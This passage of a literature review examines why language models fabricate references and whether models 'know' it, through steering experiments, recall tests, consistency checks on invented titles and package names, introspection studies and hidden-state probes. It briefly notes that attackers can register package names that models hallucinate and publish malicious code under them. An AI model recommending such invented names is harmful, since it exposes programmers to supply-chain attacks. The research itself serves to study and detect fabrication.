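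The known feature did no better in a test with abbreviations. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of a rare one such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of this gain, but copying only the value of the known feature recovered none. The information behind the gain was evidently elsewhere in the hidden state.

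A broader measure of familiarity worked better. Che and Li used the average difference between the hidden states of known and unknown names as a direction, and swapped values along it between matched questions. Llama 3.1 8B abstained 45 percentage points more often on questions about unknown names than on questions about known ones. Giving a known name the value of an unknown one reproduced 89% of that gap, but the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. For the two published features, none of the four corresponding effects was clearly different from zero.

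In Llama, making a known name look as unfamiliar as a naturally unknown one is nearly enough to make the model abstain. Making an unknown name look familiar barely reduces abstention, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. This second result fits poorly with the account of the Karpathy error, which requires familiarity to switch abstention off. The Gemma result fits that account better. Neither model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody has run these swaps on questions about authors and their papers.

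In one newer model, familiarity controls abstention in both directions. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B about Polish athletes. Steering the model towards unfamiliarity raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up their biographies. The formula for the added vector implies that the vector was about 39% as long as the hidden state in the first case and 13% in the second, far shorter than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments.

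These changes were still not small. Random vectors of the same lengths often reduced the output to nonsense, and the intervention applied to every token rather than just the name. But there is also some evidence from the unmodified model, which tended to decline to answer about the well-known athletes whose names produced less familiar internal activity (AUC 0.955).

Other studies confirm that models distinguish known from unknown names, but disagree about whether researchers can use this difference to control the models. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, with an AUC of 0.814. According to Che and Li, steering with this feature did not improve the model's calibration. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found directions linked to invented facts about unknown names, and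 could use these directions to change a model's behaviour with little disruption.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports the sharpest gap between detecting fake names and controlling the model's response to them. From layer 5 onwards, fake names were perfectly separable from real ones (AUC 1.0), but steering along the direction that separated them barely changed behaviour and if anything made fabrication worse. The paper traces this to a mechanism that copies the name from the question into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the name is unknown. The gap appeared in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and existed before post-training.

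### Many models answer by default

Not all language models abstain by default as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these questions named a year. Another 153 questions were about obscure facts that the training data probably contained, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. The model got about two thirds of these wrong and abstained on none.

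This model therefore seems to abstain when it detects signs that a question is about recent events, rather than when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Kazei found no distinct feature for wrong answers, and describes them as what happens when the model tries to answer by default and misses a fact. This is roughly the reverse of Anthropic's account, in which the model abstains unless something suppresses that tendency.

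Kazei's steering experiments also suggest that abstention depends heavily on the first word. Pushing the hidden state towards refusal could make Qwen3-1.7B start every reply with a typical refusal opening, but only about a third of these replies became refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the hidden state the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left already correct answers intact. Steering therefore affected whether the model attempted an answer, but apparently not its ability to answer correctly.

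Some models hardly ever abstain. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers each from Qwen3-14B and two models adapted to Polish, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B. The models never refused, though a quarter of the answers were about invented names. Yet their hidden states contained information about which names were real, since a probe on those states separated real names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93.

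Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four models that abstained, in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as special caution about biographies, on top of any effect of familiarity. The difference also means that we can't use a model's abstention rate on questions about people to predict how often it would abstain when asked for a reference.

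These differences presumably come from post-training. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly in tests, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent. Developers can also use the internal signal directly. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method that trains the effect of steering into a model's weights, so that nobody has to steer the model while it runs.

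### Knowing the author but not the papers

The Karpathy explanation also assumes that a model can recognise a name well before it has reliable facts about its bearer. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence about particular features. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Bielik models to describe 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, each in a single sentence. Even in the smallest model, internal activity before the answer separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Accuracy depended far more on size:

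| Model | Famous athletes described correctly in all five attempts | Same, by a more lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik Minitron-7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict standard also failed some answers only because they were cut off, so the lenient column is probably fairer. Even by the lenient standard, the smallest model failed on 36 athletes whose names it clearly distinguished from invented ones. The small models often identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Of the 2,520 answers across all three groups, only two were refusals and one was hedged.

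A reference with a real author and an invented title has much the same structure. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that an author's fame does little to help a model recall the author's obscure papers. If so, fame may make the model more likely to name such a paper without making its answer much more accurate. But a model is likely to recall more papers by a famous author, so the risk of an invented title should be greatest when a question asks for something specific, such as a minor paper or one from a particular year.

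The prominent names in the excess references that Zhao and colleagues counted are consistent with this, but weak evidence for it. A model that composes an author list will favour common names even if they have no effect on whether it abstains.

Fame alone does not explain which wrong answer a model gives, either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, only one of whom fitted the question. In every setting, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for famous names would have led to more. One GPT model was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and in 13.5% of the others. The errors seemed to come from specific associations between a scientist and an institution, award or field. The link between Karpathy and deep learning is an association of this kind, though the study tested which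 answer models chose, not whether they would answer at all.

Researchers could fairly easily run a larger version of the Karpathy test. They could ask a model for papers by several hundred authors of varying fame, and separately ask it who wrote each author's real papers. The model would be unable to attribute some famous authors' papers to them. If recognising a name can trigger an answer without knowledge of the author's papers, the model should still abstain less often for these authors than for unknown ones, and most of the titles it gives should be wrong.

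## What questioning a model reveals about its knowledge

A model that gives the wrong authors for a paper may never have learned the right ones, or it may have learned them but failed to produce them. The answer looks the same either way, but anyone can ask the model about the same fact in several ways and compare the answers, without access to its weights or hidden states.

### Completing, answering and recognising

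Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested three abilities on facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). To test completion, they gave a model typically about 100 words of the article, stopping just before the words it had to supply, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. To test answering, they asked four short questions without the article. Two direct questions followed the article's order (where did Oasis play its first gig?), and two reverse questions inverted it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). To test recognition, they asked the same four questions as multiple choice, with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones.

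Each model answered every question eight times, and passed it if more than half of the gradable answers were right. Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two completion tasks, and knows the fact if it passes all four short questions. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the fact from other things it has learned.

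The study covered 2,150 facts and 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25% to 33% (26% to 34% in the results section), and with thinking they still missed 11% to 12%. Models designed for thinking used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not know directly.

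Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because passing at least one task out of two is easier than passing four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, and the results were independent, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though it is equally good at completing and answering. Real results are presumably not independent, because a model that can answer one wording of a question can often answer another, so this example exaggerates the effect. A gap remains even without the reverse questions, since GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for only 82.9% of the facts it encoded.

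Rare facts were much harder to recall but only slightly less likely to be in the weights. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. This changes how we should read Kandpal and colleagues' earlier finding that models do badly on facts with few relevant documents. A small model may well not have stored such a fact, while a much stronger model may have stored it and still answer wrongly. In Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for Gemma 3 27B.

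Reverse questions also show that a model can recognise an answer it can't produce. GPT-5 passed them for 74% of the facts it encoded, 9 percentage points below its score on direct questions. But when the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models find facts they have already stored. Thinking made the models' answers more consistent, so it did not work simply by producing more varied guesses. It also recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts a model had not encoded. The comparison with encoded facts slightly favors their conclusion, because an encoded fact may have missed the standard by one question out of four, while a fact the model never encoded usually missed it by more.

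### Would page numbers and DOIs give the same result?

Calderon and colleagues did not test page numbers or DOIs. The closest equivalent of their completion task would be to give a model part of a real bibliography, ending just before a page number, and check whether it supplies the number. A model might well pass this test and still give the wrong page when a user asks for it in a chat, since Carlini and colleagues found that models completed more passages when prompts were longer.

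Models are much less likely to have stored 95% of page numbers, because page numbers don't appear in many different wordings, as facts in Wikipedia articles often do. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 often got page numbers wrong even for highly cited papers, but did not try the completion test.

The test would also need different standards for different fields of a reference. Suppose a model knows only that a paper appeared in one of two years, and guesses between them at random each time. It has a 36% chance of getting at least five of eight answers right, and a 59% chance of doing so on at least one of two tasks. It would therefore seem to encode more than half of the years it guessed. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out facts that were easy to guess. For a page number with 500 equally likely values, passing by luck is practically impossible.

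Thinking could help a model work out a DOI that follows a rule. If the identifier is arbitrary, such as an arXiv serial number, thinking can at best help the model retrieve a number already in its weights.

The closest evidence on references, from tests of GPT-5.5, is encouraging but indirect. Mobini and colleagues found that the share of references with correct details rose 10.2 points, from 61.5% at low effort to 71.7% at high effort, while the share they could verify rose 6.5 points. Higher effort therefore seems to have improved the details as well as the choice of works, although the model may also have chosen better-known works, whose details are easier to recall. The researchers checked titles, authors, years and any DOI or arXiv number, but not page numbers, and they did not report results for identifiers separately.

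### Recognition comes before production

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether a model learns to recognise a fact before it can produce it. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, for instance that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten different sentences. During training, they asked each model to name the cure (generation) and to say whether a proposed cure was right (verification). They proposed both right and wrong cures, so a model could not do well by always agreeing.

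In all eight models, verification became accurate before generation did. The gap between the two usually closed with more training, but the training loss did not show when it opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation accuracy collapsed, while verification accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model may therefore be able to confirm an author or a year that it can no longer produce.

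Similar gaps appear in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about such a score, and Alice is right. If we ask GPT 5.4 about each proposed score separately, and its two answers are independent, it will accept only Alice's 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both about 10% and neither about 18%.

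A model can recognise a correct answer it has not stored, because recognising an answer takes much less information than producing it. For example, a model might have learned only that an article's first page is in a certain range of 100 pages, out of 500. If it accepts any page in that range, it will accept the right one every time and reject about 80% of random wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 90%. But it will be right only 1% of the time when it has to produce the page number.

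Models were worse at rejecting a false claim about which song held a chart position if the song named had held it the week before or after, compared with a random song from the top ten. A model that checks its own references faces something like the harder test, because it produced the wrong detail by assigning it a high probability.

Davidson and colleagues tested language models on Mega Millions draws from 2002 to 2024. They found no year in which both generation and verification became fully reliable, as they did for recent basketball scores and share prices. Of the data in the study, lottery numbers are the most like arbitrary identifiers, because they follow no rule and few pages repeat them. We should probably expect similar results for the volume and page numbers of little-cited papers.

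Davidson and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve generation. They compared levels of effort, whereas Calderon and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with theirs, switched thinking on and off. The two studies also tested different facts. Thinking about Oasis may bring up other facts that lead to the Boardwalk, but little that a model could write about a basketball game would lead to its exact score. If that explanation is right, thinking should help more with authors than with page numbers.

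In a further experiment on facts that change, the researchers retrained their models on a new answer. The models then produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. References can also change, since a paper often has one year as a preprint and another in a journal. A model that accepts both years may have learned two correct versions, but a reference that combines the preprint's year with the journal's volume is corrupted.

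### Asking who wrote a paper

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of whether questions alone can expose an invented reference. They picked 200 computer-science topics at random from a standard classification and asked six models for five existing titles on each topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it invented if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the automatic label on at least 99.

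The researchers questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. For the direct question, they asked whether the reference existed, using three wordings and collecting ten answers to each. The score was the share of answers containing "yes". For the indirect question, they asked who wrote the work three times, in separate sessions so that the model could not see its earlier answers. They then had the same model estimate how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the score was the average overlap.

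One title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly, the model answered that the paper existed. When asked who wrote it, it gave three different answers:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears in more than one of the three lists, so each of the three pairs of lists has an overlap of 0% and the title scores 0. If two lists had been identical and the third entirely different, the pairs would have scored 100%, 0% and 0%, for an average of 33%. The indirect question succeeded here, although the direct one failed.

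All the names belong to real researchers in theoretical computer science. The last two, Rao and Yehudayoff, were not a random guess, because they wrote a 2020 textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. The model had apparently learned something about the book, but the link between the title and its authors was too weak to produce the same answer each time. Inconsistent answers therefore don't show that a model has no relevant knowledge.

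| Model | Invented titles | Most accurate single type of question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Whether it exists (AUC 0.887), just ahead of who wrote it (0.878) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% | Who wrote it |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Who wrote it |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Whether it exists |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Who wrote it |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Whether it exists |

Combining both types of question gave the best result for every model. But Agrawal and colleagues describe the questions as ineffective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models, and Llama 2 7B did worst. A model evidently needs to know a fair number of real authors before its inconsistent answers about invented works stand out.

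The errors went in both directions. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, then named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, two of three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Other titles were real, but the models could not name their authors consistently.

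Calderon and colleagues' results suggest one reason for that last kind of error. Most references list the authors before the title, so asking who wrote a given paper reverses the usual order, and reverse questions are harder for models. A question about the journal or volume would follow that order. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the venue and year, but warn that one paper can appear in several venues and in different years.

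*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* found that questioning a model separated real titles from invented ones fairly well. It concludes that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference, and that better ways of generating text might therefore reduce the problem without new training. The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first, because questioning can separate the titles even if the model does not represent anywhere that a title is invented.

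### When invented names repeat

Consistency measures how concentrated a model's answers are. If a model gives possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two independent attempts agree is

P(agree) = p₁² + p₂² + …

If a model is asked the same question twice, the chance that its answers match doesn't depend on whether they are true. The chance is 0.2% if the model guesses evenly among 500 pages, and at least 81% if it gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time.

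This suggests that checking for consistency should work best for details with many plausible values, such as author lists and page numbers. It should work badly for years, because two guesses between 2010 and 2011 will agree half the time. But guesses are rarely spread evenly, so a model that defaults to "pages 1 to 10" when it has no better answer will repeat that too.

Software packages are pieces of reusable code that programmers download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. They are a good test because so many package names are plausible that a model that spread its guesses evenly would rarely invent the same one twice. For *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and compared the packages they recommended with the registries'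 lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Such errors are dangerous because an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it.

To see whether the errors were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the false name came back in all ten runs, and for 39% it never came back. It came back more than once for 58%, so a rule that accepts any name a model repeats would have accepted many of these. The sample favours persistent names, because names a model produces often are more likely to appear in the first run. But users encounter false names in the same way, so 43% is a reasonable estimate of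 what they would see with those models and prompts.

Newer models can be even more consistent. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examined invented names for skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent instructions for a task. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common false name for a prompt 7.8 times out of 10 on average, and all 10 times in 53% of cases. Open-weight models gave theirs only 1.5 to 2.0 times. On a consistency test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's invented names would look much more like knowledge than those from the open-weight models.

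Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a reference is real than repetition by one model, as Naser found for titles, but models can also agree on a false name. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 81% of the false package names each came from only one model. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. False names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned, and all five models invented the same 104 names. Those 104 were under 5% of the distinct false names but, by the published totals, accounted for 42% of all mentions of false names.

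A package that five models recommend is still far more likely to be real than not, because over 95% of all mentions were of real packages. But the errors that agreement between models fails to catch are also the ones users are most likely to meet. Churilov suggests that models share these errors because they learned from the same tutorials, which sometimes use informal package names, or because they extend the same naming convention too far. Just over half of the 104 names differed from a real one by a single character.

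The labels need checking as well. An earlier version of Churilov's study listed 127 shared names, but 26 of them came from correct code. Python programs can load a package under a name that differs from its registry name, and the software had wrongly labeled these names as invented.

Spracklen and colleagues asked four models "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" about a mixture of real and invented names. Three were right more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama tended to call every name valid. So a model can repeat a false name in every run and still reject it when asked, which is another example of the gap between generation and verification.

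Spracklen and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that models implicitly understand their own errors. But the models judged names from other models about as well as their own, with an average precision (how often a verdict is right) of 0.80 for both. The comparison is rough, because one set of names may have been harder to judge, but it gives no sign that a model has special insight into the names it invented.

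### Can a model report where a detail came from?

It would be much simpler to ask a model whether it recalled a detail or made it up. For the answer to be more than an informed guess, the model would need what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You can tell you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

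*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether a model can describe its own state better than another model that sees the same text, as it should if it has privileged access to that state. The experiment used temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model wrote a sentence and reported whether its temperature was high or low, and other models tried to infer the same thing from the sentence. An earlier study had found that a model could report its temperature correctly. But anyone can tell that a strange sentence probably came from a high temperature, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that such reports follow the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting.

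A model may call a paper real because its title sounds like a real one. Agrawal and colleagues found that asking a model directly whether a paper exists tended to fail on plausible titles such as "A survey on X". Another model could judge the same title the same way. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this kind of judgement on ordinary questions by having five models predict whether each of five models had answered correctly. The models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than that of others.

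*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines a study that comes close to the question of where an answer originates. In that study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a statement that contradicted something they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the models' hidden states represented the learned answer and the contradicting one, sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and asked the models to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for the contradicting one.

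Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as France and Rome, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers had no information about the conflict, but they were right 50% and 55% of the time, which was at least as good as the model. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers and the model both relied on properties such as how common the names are. A model that labels its references "recalled" or "guessed" could similarly call details recalled when the author or journal is famous.

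They also argue that privileged access isn't enough. A model uses its hidden states in everything it does, so a report can depend on those states without the model representing anything about them. In a second experiment, they told models that a researcher might be adding "thoughts" to their internal activity. Some models detected these additions fairly well. But the models often gave the same report when nobody had changed their activity and they had merely been prompted to be obsessed with a topic, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

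Models also have trouble identifying the source of information within a single conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models complete word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied the second word and the model repeated it, and in others the model chose its own. When asked for the source immediately, the models identified their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they were right about 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's, compared with 50% for guessing. Without feedback, the figures were 38.5% and 76.3%, so the models tended to attribute their own words to the user. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that the models' stated confidence after the delay did not predict whether they were right.

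This does not measure how well models distinguish what they learned in training from what they invented. The information needed to answer was present earlier in the conversation, whereas a model that invents a page number has no comparable record of having done so.

The most relevant self-report experiment, in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), concerns words that a model fails to produce. Models could reply with the word, with a label meaning that they knew it but could not retrieve it, or with "don't know". As in Calderon and colleagues' study, the models could recognise some of the words they had failed to produce but not others, which showed that some words were stored and others were missing. But the models claimed to know both kinds about equally often. Even when they were asked straight after a failed attempt, the odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no difference.

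A model's consistent reports about itself are not necessarily accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour were very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. Expressions of caution are also a poor guide to whether references are real. Mobini and colleagues scored summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning for signs of uncertainty. Within each level of effort, more cautious summaries did not consistently go with more or fewer verifiable references. Harder topics may have produced both more caution and more errors, which could hide a real benefit of caution.

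Some evidence does favour privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict its behaviour better than an explanation from a model of another family that gave the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after special training, models describe their own internal features more accurately than other models do, even more capable ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but attributes this to the abstractions a model has learned and can use, not to awareness of its own processing. If so, a model might predict quite well which kinds of reference it gets wrong, yet be unable to tell which page number it has just made up.

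None of these studies covered references. To test a model's knowledge of its own references, researchers could ask a model with public training data to label each detail in them as recalled or guessed, then ask a second model with similar knowledge to label the same details. They could check the labels by searching the first model's training data for each detail. If the first model's labels were no more accurate than the second's, the first model would be judging only how plausible the details were.

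## Whether hidden states separate recalled from composed details

Questioning a model tests only what it writes, but researchers who run an open model can also record its hidden states as it writes and check whether they differ between recalled and composed details. Most studies have instead compared true and false details, because truth is easier to label. This contrast is slightly different, since a model can compose a correct year by a lucky guess or recall a wrong page number from a widely copied faulty reference.

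### Building a probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued early on that hidden states reveal falsehood in statements a model reads or generates. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes their method. They fed true and false statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, recorded the hidden states at five layers, and trained a small neural network on each layer to tell them apart. Despite the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, this task did not require the network to detect lying. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, still includes a version of their method.

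Every token has its own hidden states, so researchers must choose which token to probe. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes work best on the exact answer, such as the word "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 at the last token of the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was much smaller (0.83 against 0.81).

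A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. There was no answer yet to be true or false, so the probe must have detected something about the question, such as how much information the model had stored about its subject.

The next step is to label the details as right or wrong, which a language model does poorly when it can't look them up. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 without internet access for this step. It marked as correct a sentence saying that the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Golden State Warriors play only in California, although the newspaper published no such article. A probe trained on labels like this will learn to classify plausible inventions as correct.

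Researchers convert the score of a linear probe into a probability p that the detail is wrong. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower a loss, which is −ln p for a wrong detail and −ln(1 − p) for a right one. For a wrong author, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the two groups. For example, GPT-4o's literature reviews contained far more fabricated citations on binge eating than on depression, so a probe could do fairly well on them just by recognising the topic. Azaria and Mitchell guarded against this by training on five topics and testing on a sixth. This removes clues specific to one topic, but not those shared by all topics, such as the fame of the people involved.

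### Invented details in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model writes it. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and repeated key tests on three models from other families. Their prompts asked for detailed answers on many subjects. About 1,000 of them asked for references throughout the text, and 500 were about landmark US court cases.

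Claude Sonnet 4 picked out names, dates, citations and other details from the answers and searched the web for each one. It labelled each detail as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. The details included "Fama, 1970" and "Psychological Science, 19(11), 1172-1178". Each got a single label, so one wrong page number would make the whole journal reference wrong.

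A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, because only the last token of "born in 2002" may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also tested a LoRA probe, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's weights. This probe detects more errors but can change what the model writes unless training penalises such changes.

The researchers compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity measures how improbable the chosen token was. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten continuations, grouped them by meaning and measured how much the meanings varied. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

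| Test | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Long answers on medicine, law and people, or with citations | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Long health answers (not used in training) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics (not used in training) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The linear probe's advantage over uncertainty measures is largest in long answers, probably because prose allows many acceptable next words, so a model can be uncertain about phrasing but not about facts. In short answers, uncertainty measures can be just as good. For Llama 3.1 8B, entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics.

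Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination also worked much better on trivia (AUC 0.81 to 0.89) than on long answers (0.58 to 0.68), and extra training on that question barely helped.

These probes are still too weak for routine use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported details, the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 65% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. The researchers also used a probe to stop the model and make it abstain whenever a token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the published rates imply that this cut wrong answers from 55% to 9% of all questions, but also cut correct ones from 21% to 10%.

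Inaccurate labels limit what we can conclude from any of these scores. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and labelled all of those correctly, but it also flagged 15.8% of the details they had not changed.

Suppose 30 of every 100 details are wrong, and Claude flags all 30 along with 11 of the 70 correct ones. A detector that perfectly separated wrong details from correct ones would rank the 30 above every unflagged detail, but the other 11 would tie with the unflagged ones. Its AUC would be (30 + 5.5)/41, or about 0.87, no better than the linear probe's. A higher score could mean that the labels are more accurate on real answers than in this example, or that the probe has learned to predict Claude's mistakes. Some of these mistakes are probably predictable, because Claude was instructed to be sceptical of obscure claims. A probe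 that partly measures obscurity would then score higher for flagging real but little-known works.

### What transfer reveals

Obeso and colleagues trained some probes only on long answers. When tested on short answers, these came within 0.05 AUC of specialised probes. Probes trained only on short answers trailed specialised probes by about 0.10 on long ones. Performance was similar across dates, people, organisations and other general categories, but the researchers did not report results for citations separately.

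When one model processed another model's answers, a probe on the first model's hidden states also detected the errors, with AUCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for the first model's own answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that do not depend on the model.

The probe does nearly as well when Gemma reads references that Llama wrote as it does on Gemma's own answers. Gemma's hidden states contain no record of how Llama produced a reference. They can show only whether the text agrees with what Gemma has learned, or whether it looks like the kind of text that tends to be wrong. Most of the probe's success therefore need not come from any trace of recall or composition.

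All the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because these answers contained correct facts that the smaller models had never learned. That would fit a role for the model's knowledge. But the text itself may also matter, as Naser's classifier shows for references, and Obeso and colleagues did not include a text-only classifier among their baselines.

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the model's token probabilities. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as different sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several task-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one. A probe that works on trivia may therefore need retraining to work on bibliographies.

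### The case for hidden knowledge

A probe may also find correct answers that the model fails to give. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. The model's ordinary answer to these questions was nearly always wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement, but the probe could still find a correct answer among the samples.

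Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put this idea to a stricter test. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

where each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and its order is correct if the right answer scores higher. The score can come from a probe on the hidden states (internal knowledge) or from the model's token probabilities (external knowledge). If the internal K is clearly higher than any external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

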